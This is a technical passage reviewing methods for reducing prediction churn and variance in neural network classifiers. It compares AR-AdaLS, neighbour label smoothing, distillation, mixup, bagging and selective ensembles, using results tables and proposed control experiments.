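On ordinary test images, AR-AdaLS, standard label smoothing and an ensemble of five networks had similarly low calibration error. AR-AdaLS was better calibrated than standard label smoothing on the most fragile images. It also had the lowest calibration error of any single-network method on corrupted images, which have added noise, blur, simulated weather or digital distortions. It was about as well calibrated as the ensemble on corrupted CIFAR-10, but the ensemble was better calibrated on heavily corrupted ImageNet images.

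Ensembling several AR-AdaLS networks worsened calibration on clean images. Averaging predictions that disagree lowers confidence, so an ensemble of well-calibrated networks tends to be underconfident. For example, if four of five networks give a class a probability of 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.1, the average is 0.74. Qin and colleagues corrected this by using the ensemble's average prediction to compute the confidence and accuracy in the update, and training all five networks on the resulting labels.

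### Effect on prediction variance

AR-AdaLS had the lowest prediction variance on clean test images too, but the full figures are for corrupted images. The table gives their variance in hundredths, averaged over 19 types of corruption for CIFAR-10 and 15 for ImageNet. Corruption severity runs from level 1 (mildest) to level 5. AdaLS is the same adaptive method without the groups, so it adjusts one label value for the whole training set.

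| Dataset and method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 7.85 | 9.69 | 11.2 | 13.1 | 16.0 | 11.6 |
| CIFAR-10, label smoothing | 5.54 | 6.95 | 8.11 | 9.65 | 11.8 | 8.41 |
| CIFAR-10, AdaLS | 5.47 | 6.87 | 7.95 | 9.44 | 11.5 | 8.25 |
| CIFAR-10, AR-AdaLS | 4.21 | 5.06 | 5.73 | 6.66 | 8.24 | 5.98 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 5.28 | 6.39 | 7.37 | 8.23 | 8.29 | 7.11 |
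| ImageNet, label smoothing | 4.86 | 5.84 | 6.78 | 7.55 | 7.41 | 6.49 |
| ImageNet, AdaLS | 4.79 | 5.77 | 6.66 | 7.51 | 7.56 | 6.46 |
| ImageNet, AR-AdaLS | 4.53 | 5.49 | 6.12 | 6.76 | 6.66 | 5.91 |

AdaLS is the right comparison for judging the groups because it shares the rest of the method. Compared with AdaLS, adding the groups lowered mean variance by about 28% on CIFAR-10 and 9% on ImageNet. AdaLS alone, which involves no targeting, lowered variance from 11.6 to 8.25 on CIFAR-10 and from 7.11 to 6.46 on ImageNet, more than half of the total reduction on each dataset. On ImageNet, the benefit of grouping grew from about 5% at the mildest level to 12% at the most severe.

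AdaLS and AR-AdaLS used different step sizes $\alpha$, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the groups. With the smaller CIFAR-10 network, $\alpha$ was 0.05 for AdaLS and 0.005 for AR-AdaLS. On ImageNet, AdaLS kept $\alpha$ at 0.03, while AR-AdaLS used 0.001 for 60 passes and 0.05 for the last 30. Qin and colleagues chose these values for good calibration, and both methods aim for the same balance between confidence and accuracy, so the difference in step size probably explains little of the gap.

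### Lower variance with the same predicted classes

Suppose that a training method pulls every probability part of the way towards $1/Z$, the value for a network with no preference between the classes:

$$p'_k = c\,p_k + \frac{1-c}{Z}$$

The class with the highest probability stays the same, but all differences between runs shrink by a factor of $c$, and the variance by a factor of $c^2$. With $c = 0.9$, variance falls by 19% and churn does not change.

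For example, five runs on a two-class task might give class 1 probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.45. Pulling them towards 0.5 with $c = 0.9$ gives 0.86, 0.77, 0.41, 0.68 and 0.455. The variance falls from 0.0475 to 0.0385, but three runs still predict class 1 and two still predict the other class.

If smoothing with $\epsilon = 0.02$ (so $c = 0.98$) only did this, variance would fall by just 4%, whereas standard smoothing lowered it by 28% on corrupted CIFAR-10. Limiting the score gaps can reduce variance much more. If three runs have a score gap of +6 and two have a gap of −6, the probabilities are close to 1 and 0 and the variance is 0.297. Dividing every score by three gives gaps of +2 and −2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and a variance of 0.174. This lowers the variance by 41% without changing any run's predicted class.

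The flip formula leads to the same conclusion. If softening shrinks the mean score gap and the noise between runs by the same factor, the chance of a flip doesn't change. To make predictions steadier, softening would have to shrink the noise by a larger factor than it shrinks the mean gap.

AdaLS does not rule out this explanation, because targeting also makes shrinkage more effective at lowering variance. Suppose the fragile half of a test set has a variance of 0.10 and the robust half 0.01, for an average of 0.055. Setting $c$ to 0.9 for every image lowers the average to 0.045. Setting it to 0.8 for fragile images and 1 for robust ones lowers the average to 0.037, even though the average amount of shrinkage is the same. The targeted version therefore looks 17% more stable than the untargeted one, although neither changes any predicted class.

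Qin and colleagues' explanation of their calibration results suggests that something like this happened. They say AR-AdaLS learned to make less confident predictions on corrupted images, which reduced overconfidence. Lower confidence should also lower the variance of those predictions. The single-network methods had similar accuracy, so accuracy gives no separate reason to think churn fell.

The reduction in variance is still useful to anyone who uses the probabilities, for example to rank patients by risk, but it may make no difference to someone who acts only on the predicted class.

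### How closely variance and churn are related in practice

In real predictions, the variance of the correct class's probability can be low even when the predicted class often changes between runs. Datta, Nandi and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Local Instability in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a language model 50 times with different seeds to sort requests to a voice assistant into topics. For the request "search for gluten free menus", the probability of the correct topic, cooking, had a standard deviation of only 0.06. Yet 28 runs chose "lists", 18 chose "takeaway" and the other four each chose a topic that no other run chose, so 57% of pairs of runs disagreed. Nearly all the switching was between wrong topics, which can leave the probability of the correct one almost unchanged.

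Datta and colleagues found that, across all requests, this standard deviation rose roughly in line with label entropy, which measures how widely the runs' predictions are spread over different classes. Variance can therefore be a reasonable way to find unstable inputs under one training method. It is harder to use for comparing two methods, because one may have changed the network's overall confidence.

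In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove that two models can predict different classes for an input only if the total difference between their probabilities is larger than the smaller of their confidence gaps. A model's confidence gap is the difference between its top two probabilities. Pulling all probabilities towards $1/Z$ shrinks the total difference and the confidence gaps by the same factor, so a smaller total difference is, on its own, weak evidence of less churn.

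They also tried the opposite of label smoothing, adding a term to the training error that rewards confident predictions. They measured both churn and soft churn, which compares the models' probabilities after dividing each model's by its highest one. With one form of this reward, soft churn fell by 23% on both CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, but churn fell by only 4% and 1%, respectively. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, soft churn fell while churn rose very slightly. So a measure designed to approximate churn can improve considerably while churn hardly changes.

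Another form of the reward lowered churn slightly on all five datasets, including from 15.22% to 14.92% on ImageNet. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because Bhojanapalli and colleagues reported the setting with the lowest churn for each method. Calibration got worse on all three datasets where they measured it, with the ECE on ImageNet rising from 0.037 to 0.062. Lower churn can therefore occur without better calibration, and a method that adjusts labels to improve calibration may not reduce churn.

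The two kinds of measure also rank datasets differently. Among the nine chemistry datasets in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, one on the heat stability of porous materials had the highest churn, 21.8%, but the smallest average distance between the probabilities predicted by two runs. The dataset with the largest distance had a churn of 15.2%.

### Softer labels can also reduce churn

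None of this shows that AR-AdaLS leaves churn unchanged. In *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn*, Bahri and Jiang (2021) measured churn directly by training each network five times on the same data. Standard label smoothing produced less churn than ordinary training in all six of their tasks.

| Task | Smoothing $\epsilon$ | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, smoothed | Churn, ordinary | Churn, smoothed |
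|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.9 | 86.64% | 87.26% | 14.64% | 13.46% |
| MNIST | 0.9 | 97.98% | 98.15% | 2.28% | 1.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.8 | 88.95% | 88.46% | 9.13% | 7.20% |
| CelebA faces, smiling | 0.05 | 89.67% | 89.39% | 7.30% | 6.77% |
| CelebA faces, high cheekbones | 0.005 | 83.93% | 83.73% | 10.18% | 8.68% |
| Phishing websites | 0.8 | 96.30% | 96.63% | 2.25% | 1.26% |

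Accuracy fell slightly in three of the tasks, so better accuracy cannot explain the lower churn there. The churn reductions range from 7% to 44%, but they may somewhat overstate the benefit of smoothing. Bahri and Jiang chose the amount of smoothing by test accuracy and, among settings with nearly equal accuracy, by churn, while ordinary training had no such setting to choose.

In four of the six tasks, they also used far more smoothing than the 0.02 in Qin and colleagues' standard version, and heavy smoothing may work differently. During training, the push on the correct class's score is the label value minus the network's current probability. For a mislabelled image whose given class has a probability of 0.2, the push is 0.80 with an ordinary label and 0.75 with a label value of 0.95. Mild smoothing therefore does little to stop the network from memorising the error until it has mostly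 done so. With ten classes and $\epsilon = 0.9$, the label value is 0.19, which is already below the current probability, so the score would not be pushed up at all. If memorised examples make nearby predictions unstable, heavy smoothing could reduce churn more directly than mild smoothing.

Bahri and Jiang then smoothed each label using the labels of similar examples, which often lowered churn further. Their results make it plausible that AR-AdaLS reduces churn somewhat, but they do not show that attack distance is a good way to choose which labels to soften.

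### Later work on the method

The same researchers and one new co-author later applied the idea to altered training images in *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Their method, AutoLabel, softens the label of a rotated, distorted or attacked image according to how far it differs from the original. It groups images by the strength of the alteration, applies the same alterations to validation images, and lowers the label value if the network is overconfident on them.

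The size of AutoLabel's update depends on the group's ECE, while AR-AdaLS uses the difference between the group's average confidence and accuracy. If half of a group's predictions are overconfident by 0.10 and the other half are underconfident by 0.06, that difference is only 0.02, but the ECE can be 0.08, which makes the step four times as large. AutoLabel also never sets the label value below the group's validation accuracy, while AR-AdaLS allows it to fall almost to $1/Z$.

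AutoLabel improved accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, especially on corrupted images. When combined with adversarial training, it also narrowed the gap between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on attacked ones. But these results do not measure churn, and AutoLabel groups images by how much they have been altered, not by how easy the originals were to attack. There seems to be no published independent replication of AR-AdaLS, and no published measurement of its churn.

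### An experiment that could settle the question

The simplest way to check whether churn fell along with variance is to count how often the runs disagree on the predicted class. This needs no new training if the outputs of Qin and colleagues' runs still exist, because they had to compute class probabilities for every run to obtain their variances, and those probabilities give the predicted classes.

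If it did, finding out why would require further controls. Qin and colleagues did not include a version with random groups, or one that ranked images by a different score. A good random control would record the label values that AR-AdaLS gives its ten groups throughout training and assign the same values to random groups of images. This would be better than letting AR-AdaLS adjust the labels of ten random groups, because those groups would all have about the same gap between confidence and accuracy. They would therefore end up with similar labels, and the method would turn into AdaLS.

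| Training method to compare with AR-AdaLS | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with scores divided by a constant afterwards to match AR-AdaLS's average confidence | Any effect beyond a general loss of confidence |
| AdaLS, with the same step size | The effect of giving different groups different labels |
| The label values from AR-AdaLS, assigned to random groups | The effect of choosing which images get the softest labels |
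| AR-AdaLS with groups based on logit margin | The benefit of running an attack |

Dividing the scores by a constant changes no predicted class, so the first control has exactly the churn of ordinary training. Its variance would show how much of AR-AdaLS's apparent gain lower confidence alone could produce. The logit-margin version matters because logit margins can also rank training images, with much less computation.

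*Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* provides a suitable way to compare the methods, which is to train each one ten times and compare all 45 pairs of runs on the same test images. That would be enough to detect a large effect. Churn between Bhojanapalli and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 networks averaged 5.72%, with a standard deviation of 0.18 percentage points, so a 28% reduction, equal to the fall in variance from grouping, would lower churn by 1.6 points. The runs should differ only in seed at first, and a separate test should vary the training sample.

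The experiment should also include a method known to reduce churn with similar or less compute. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained two networks side by side, penalised differences between their predictions, and kept only one of them. This lowered churn from 5.72% to 4.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.22% to 11.45% on ImageNet, and accuracy rose on both. It roughly doubled the compute needed for training, which is still much less than attacking every training image with up to 1,500 steps would require.

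## Other ways to choose which training examples to treat

AR-AdaLS has to attack every training image to decide which labels to soften, and its effect on churn is unknown. Other methods use signals that take less computation, such as the labels of similar examples, or treat every example alike. Researchers measured churn directly for several of these methods.

### Softening labels by their neighbours

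Bahri and Jiang soften a label according to how much similar training examples disagree with it. They first train an ordinary network and record its class scores for every training example. For each example, they find the $k$ training examples with the most similar scores, counting the example itself, and average their labels. They then train a new network on the labels

$$\tilde y = (1-a)\,y + a\left(\frac{b}{L} + (1-b)\,\eta_k(x)\right)$$

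where $y$ is the original label, $L$ is the number of classes and $\eta_k(x)$ is the neighbours' average. The setting $a$ controls how much of the original label to replace, and $b$ controls how much of the replacement to spread evenly over all classes. With $b=1$, this is standard label smoothing.

On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the best settings for neighbour smoothing were $k=10$, $a=1$ and $b=0.9$. If all ten neighbours share an image's label, that class gets 0.19 and each of the others gets 0.09. Standard smoothing at its best setting, $\epsilon = 0.9$, gives the same values, so the two methods differ only on images whose neighbours have mixed labels. For example, if an image of a 3 is labelled "8" but its nine other neighbours are labelled "3", neighbour smoothing favours the correct class, giving 0.18 to "3" and 0.10 to "8". Churn was 13.46% with standard smoothing and 10.98%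 with neighbour smoothing, which suggests that treating these images differently helps.

However, something else may account for part of that difference. With $a = 0.005$ the labels are almost unchanged, so the results should be similar to those of ordinary training (86.6% accuracy and 14.6% churn). Bahri and Jiang instead report 73.9% accuracy and 28.0% churn, and they do not explain why.

The method also depends on the first network not having memorised the wrong labels. If the network has learned to classify the mislabelled 3 as an "8", its scores for that image will resemble its scores for real 8s. The image's neighbours will then be mostly 8s, and the wrong label will appear correct.

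The table compares churn between five runs on the same data. Mixup trains a network on blends of two randomly chosen inputs, with their labels blended in the same proportion, so it doesn't target particular training examples.

| Task | Ordinary training | Standard smoothing | Neighbour smoothing | Mixup | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 14.64% | 13.46% | 10.98% | 9.56% | 6.61% |
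| MNIST | 2.28% | 1.65% | 1.52% | 1.59% | 0.94% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.13% | 7.20% | 6.94% | 6.77% | 4.05% |
| CelebA, smiling | 7.30% | 6.77% | 5.46% | 6.15% | 3.35% |
| CelebA, high cheekbones | 10.18% | 8.68% | 7.70% | 7.92% | 4.95% |
| Phishing websites | 2.25% | 1.26% | 1.04% | 1.80% | 0.54% |

Neighbour smoothing had 4–19% less churn than standard smoothing and was more accurate on every task. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the difference in churn was small compared with the variation between pairs of runs. Mixup did better than neighbour smoothing on two of the six tasks, so a method can reduce churn about as well without choosing examples.

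A changed prediction may correct a mistake, so Bahri and Jiang also measured churn only among examples that the first run of each pair had classified correctly. On SVHN, this churn fell from 6.0% with ordinary training to 5.3% with standard smoothing and 4.6% with neighbour smoothing.

They also prove that the neighbours' average approximates the true probability of each class. For two classes, and ignoring logarithmic factors, its error is at most

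$$C\left(\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{\alpha/D} + \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\right)$$

for $n$ training examples with $D$ features, where $\alpha$ describes how smoothly the class probability varies. Using more neighbours averages out more label noise, which shrinks the second term, but it brings in less similar examples, which increases the first. In practice the choice mattered little: raising $k$ from 10 to 500 on SVHN changed churn only from 10.98% to 11.33%. The method costs one extra training run and a search for neighbours, and the finished model is no slower than an ordinary one.

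### Choosing or weighting examples by attack distance

Carlini and colleagues used attack distance to choose which examples to train on. They sorted each training set from most to least fragile and trained networks on different slices of 5,000 consecutive examples. On MNIST, the most fragile slice gave the best test accuracy, nearly 99%. On CIFAR-10, the best slice began around the 60th percentile and gave 77%. On Fashion-MNIST, examples away from the fragile end also worked better.

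Bad labels help explain the difference. Many of the most fragile images in CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST were ambiguous or mislabelled, and about 10% of the first 5,000 were memorised exceptions by Carlini and colleagues' definition. When they deliberately mislabelled 10% of the examples in a slice, accuracy fell by about 10%, whichever slice they used.

Fragile examples became more useful as the training set grew. Choosing the most robust examples first worked better for small training sets, but the reverse was true beyond roughly 10,000 examples on Fashion-MNIST or 20,000 on CIFAR-10. This is a problem for any method that treats all fragile examples alike, because attack distance does not distinguish wrongly labelled images from rare, correctly labelled ones. Softening the labels removes errors in the first group but discards information the network needs in the second.

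These experiments measured accuracy and resistance to attack, not churn. Ranking the examples is also slow, since the $L_2$ attack takes 10 to 100 times as long as a less accurate $L_\infty$ attack.

Some forms of adversarial training also treat examples according to their margins. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) gives more weight to examples that an attack can flip in a few steps. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training adjusts each example's attack radius to its current input margin. Both aim to make networks harder to attack, though GAIRAT proved less robust than it first seemed when researchers tried attacks that rescale the network's scores. Even if such methods widen margins, they may not make predictions more stable, because the decision boundary may also move more between training runs.

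### Training towards an earlier model

In practice, people often care more about whether an updated model agrees with the one already in use than whether two new runs agree. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues explain why this matters to companies in *Launch and Iterate* (2016). To check that an update is an improvement, people label inputs on which the two models disagree and count which model is right more often. For models with 90% and 91% accuracy, ten labelled disagreements are enough if the models disagree on 1% of inputs, the lowest possible churn at those accuracies, but almost 1,000 are needed if they disagree on 19%.

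Their method trains the new model on labels that take the old model's output into account. With classes labelled −1 and +1, and $f(x)$ as the old model's score, the new label is

$$\tilde y = \begin{cases}\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,y & \text{if the old model was right}\\ \epsilon\, y & \text{if it was wrong}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ lie between 0 and 1. This is a targeted intervention, with the old model's mistakes as the signal. The new model imitates the old one where it was right and learns from the true label, possibly weakened, where it was wrong.

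Cormier and colleagues also prepare the first model for later updates. They train a chain of 30 models, each on a random 80% of the examples with a few features removed, and each trained to resemble the one before. The first release takes much more computation as a result, but later updates do not need the chain. In their tests on tabular data, the method reduced churn without harming accuracy.

Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, removed the exception for the old model's mistakes. Distillation means training one model on another's predicted probabilities. They give every example the label

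$$\tilde y = \lambda\, y + (1-\lambda)\, g(x)$$

where $g(x)$ is the old model's list of probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the old model gives the correct class a probability of 0.4. Distillation sets the label value to 0.7, whereas the targeted method ignores the 0.4 because the old model was wrong. Had the old model said 0.51 instead, the targeted method would have used its output.

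The same paper proves that distillation with the right $\lambda$ leads to the classifier that has the lowest expected error, among all possible classifiers, for a given limit on churn. This classifier mixes the true class probabilities with the old model's. In this proof, churn means a distance between predicted probabilities, not changes in the predicted class.

The experiments did count changes of class. The researchers trained each old model on 1,000 examples and each new one on those plus 1,000 more, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. For every method, they reported the lowest churn among settings at least as accurate as retraining from scratch. The table shows results for four of the datasets.

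| Dataset | Retrained from scratch | Targeted labels | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.0% | 45.8% | 29.1% |
| SVHN | 32.1% | 25.4% | 22.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18.5% | 15.8% | 11.9% |
| Electricity prices | 18.2% | 18.2% | 9.0% |

Distillation produced less churn than the targeted labels on all 24 tabular and image datasets in the main comparison. In a further test on two datasets, performance tended to worsen as the researchers singled out more of the old model's mistakes and restored their true labels.

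Distillation's advantage depends partly on how many examples the old model was trained on. It beat all the alternatives in 84% of combinations of tabular dataset and network when the old model had trained on 1,000 examples, but in only 52% when it had trained on 100. On face photographs, though, distillation's share rose from 79% to 96% when the old model had fewer examples.

These figures describe agreement with one old model, and two new runs can both be close to it while disagreeing with each other. Bahri and Jiang tested whether distillation reduces churn between runs, using the same preliminary model for all five runs. Churn fell on four of their six tasks but rose slightly on MNIST, from 2.28% to 2.66%, and on phishing websites, from 2.25% to 2.33%.

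### Ensembles that can decline to answer

Averaging an ensemble of networks treats all training examples alike, and it was the most effective method Bahri and Jiang tried. Their ensembles of five had 51–76% less churn than single networks. If five runs have independent errors, the flip formula predicts a reduction of 55%, and on five of the six tasks the measured reduction was between 51% and 59%. An ensemble of five takes five times as much computation as a single network, both to train and to make each prediction.

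Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, let an ensemble abstain when its members disagree too much. The ensemble counts the votes for the two most popular classes and computes the probability of a split at least that uneven if each class were equally likely to get a vote. It makes a prediction only if that probability is at most 5%. With ten networks, the probability is 2.1% for a 9–1 split and 10.9% for an 8–2 split, so at least nine must agree. Ensembles of five abstained on every input, because even a 5–0 split has a probability of 6.25%.

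The researchers tested seven datasets, most of them medical or financial. On six, 3.7–9.8% of test inputs changed class at least once across single networks that differed only in seed. On the small German Credit dataset, 57% did. Ensembles of ten networks never gave contradictory answers, but they abstained on some inputs. On the six larger datasets, they abstained on 2.6–5.9% of inputs when seeds varied and 1.7–3.6% when the training sets differed by one example. On German Credit, they abstained on 29% and 15%. With twenty networks per ensemble, abstention fell to 1.0–3.6% on the six larger datasets.

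The voting rule almost guarantees this absence of contradictions. Even if runs split evenly on an input, two ensembles of ten will give opposite answers in only about one in 4,300 pairs. But one ensemble can still answer where another abstains. If 90% of runs agree on an input, an ensemble of ten answers 74% of the time, so this happens in 39% of pairs. Selective ensembles therefore suit tasks where a person can decide the cases on which the ensemble abstains.

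### Churn when the training data change

*Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (May 2026) compares untargeted methods when the training sample changes. It considers 17 two-class chemistry datasets and compares the methods on nine of them. The stated rule was to keep datasets on which an ordinary network beat always guessing the more common class by at least five percentage points. The researchers did not apply this rule consistently, since they excluded one dataset on which the network's lead was 11.9 points.

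Each run trained on a bootstrap sample, which was drawn at random with replacement, was as large as the original training set, and contained about 63% of its distinct examples. Two ordinary runs differed in accuracy by 1.3–4.2 points on average, but they disagreed on 8.0–21.8% of test molecules.

Monte Carlo dropout and stochastic weight averaging did not reduce churn consistently, and neither did deep ensembles. All three methods train on a single bootstrap, whereas bagging trains each network on its own bootstrap. Monte Carlo dropout averages 20 predictions from one network, with different parts randomly switched off each time. Stochastic weight averaging averages a network's weights over the second half of training.

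The study also proposes twin-bootstrap, which trains two networks together on separate bootstrap samples, penalises differences between their predictions and averages their outputs. The table gives churn averaged over three train-test splits.

| Task | Ordinary | Deep ensemble of five | Bagging, two networks | Bagging, five networks | Twin-bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury from drugs (DILI) | 16.8% | 16.5% | 12.7% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
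| Drug processing by an enzyme (CYP2D6) | 13.3% | 13.3% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Effect on a transport protein (Pgp) | 11.0% | 11.0% | 7.6% | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| Blocking an enzyme (BACE) | 15.6% | 15.3% | 11.7% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| Light-emitting materials (TADF) | 13.4% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 8.3% |
| Heat stability of porous materials | 21.8% | 17.6% | 16.0% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| Entry to the brain (BBB-Martins) | 8.3% | 7.9% | 5.6% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
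| Entry to the brain (BBBP) | 8.3% | 8.1% | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Causing mutations (AMES) | 15.7% | 15.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% | 6.9% |

Bagging behaved much as the flip formula predicts for independent errors. The formula gives a 29% reduction for two networks and 55% for five, and the measured reductions were 24–35% and 43–52%, respectively.

These reductions may be too optimistic for a model retrained on newly collected data. Five bootstraps together contain over 99% of the original training set, so two bagged ensembles learn from almost the same examples, while two single networks, each trained on one bootstrap, share only about 40% of them. If the training set were newly collected, anything unusual about it would affect all five networks in an ensemble, and averaging would not remove the error they had in common.

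Twin-bootstrap had less churn than bagging with five networks on six of the nine datasets, and took only about twice as long to train as a single network. But its penalty needs careful tuning. The penalty strength that worked on BACE lowered accuracy by 7.1 points on heat stability, and by 26 points on an image task with a pre-trained network. With a weaker penalty, churn on the image task fell from 11.1% to 5.0% while accuracy stayed at about 87%. A model that gives every input the same class has no churn, so a churn figure is hard to interpret without the accuracy.

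Two simpler remedies did not reliably reduce churn. Changing the penalty on large weights had no detectable effect, even across a ten-thousandfold range. Adding data lowered churn on BACE from 18.2% with 200 training molecules to 14.9% with 800, but churn was 16.1% with all 968.

Class membership could be used to choose which training examples to treat without extra computation, though the study does not use it that way. On the three most imbalanced datasets, molecules in the rarer class changed prediction two to four times as often as those in the more common class. The rates were 18.0% against 5.2% on BBB-Martins, 15.7% against 6.4% on BBBP and 25.1% against 8.2% on CYP2D6. In both brain-entry datasets, the rarer class consists of molecules that do not enter the brain, although the study describes the rarer class as the one chemists care about most.

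Retraining also changed which molecules the models ranked highest. On AMES, the top-ten lists from two ordinary runs typically had at most one molecule in common, compared with six or seven under twin-bootstrap. The ranking depends on small differences between confident predictions, so it can change even when no molecule changes class.

### Finding unstable predictions without an attack

The chemistry study also tests whether entropy, computed from a single network, can predict which test molecules will change class between runs. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes. With two classes, the inputs with the highest entropy are also those with the smallest logit margin, so the test applies to both measures. The tenth of molecules with the highest entropy in one network accounted for 21–47% of all disagreements between runs, depending on the dataset.

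The study compares this with a score based on how often retrained networks disagree about a molecule, whose top tenth contained 25–60% of the disagreements. The score was almost certainly computed from all ten runs, the same ones that defined the disagreements, although the study describes it as needing only one extra run. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and at most 25 of those can disagree about any one molecule. On the heat-stability dataset, where average churn was 21.8%, even a perfect ranking could therefore place only 25.5% of the disagreements in its top tenth. The score placed 24.6% there, which is too close to that limit for a score based on one extra run.

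That makes the score close to an upper limit for any signal. Entropy found 71–97% as many disagreements as this score did, so an attack has limited room to do better on these datasets. A single extra run is still useful. Reviewing the 30% of molecules it ranked as least stable caught 48–83% of disagreements, compared with 58–100% when the ranking used all ten runs.

The table compares the methods by what they select and what they cost.

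| Method | What it selects | What it changes | Training cost | Networks per prediction | Churn measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-AdaLS | Examples with small attack distances | Labels | Attacks on all training images, then a new network | 1 | No, only prediction variance |
| Neighbour smoothing | Examples whose neighbours have other labels | Labels | Two networks and a neighbour search | 1 | Yes, between runs |
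| Slices ranked by attack distance | One part of the ranked list | The training set | Attacks on all training images, then a short training run | 1 | No, only accuracy and robustness |
| GAIRAT and MMA | Examples by margin | Example weights or attack radii | Repeated attacks during training | 1 | No, designed for robustness |
| Targeted labels from an old model | The old model's mistakes | Labels | One network, plus an optional chain of 30 | 1 | Yes, against the old model |
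| Distillation | Nothing | Labels | One network, if the old model exists | 1 | Yes, against the old model and between runs |
| Mixup | Nothing | Inputs and labels | About one network | 1 | Yes, between runs |
| Ordinary ensemble | Nothing | Averages predictions | Five networks | 5 | Yes, between seeds and between samples |
| Bagging | Nothing | Averages predictions over bootstraps | Two or five networks | 2 or 5 | Yes, between samples |
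| Twin-bootstrap | Nothing | Penalises disagreement and averages predictions | About two networks | 2 | Yes, between samples |
| Selective ensemble | Test inputs with a close vote | Withholds the answer | Ten or more networks | 10 or more | Yes, between seeds and after removing one example |

None of these studies compares attack distance with a signal that takes less compute on the same measure of churn. Bahri and Jiang measured churn but ran no attacks, while Carlini and colleagues chose training examples by attack distance but did not measure the churn of the resulting networks. Adding neighbour smoothing to a churn test of AR-AdaLS would allow a direct comparison.
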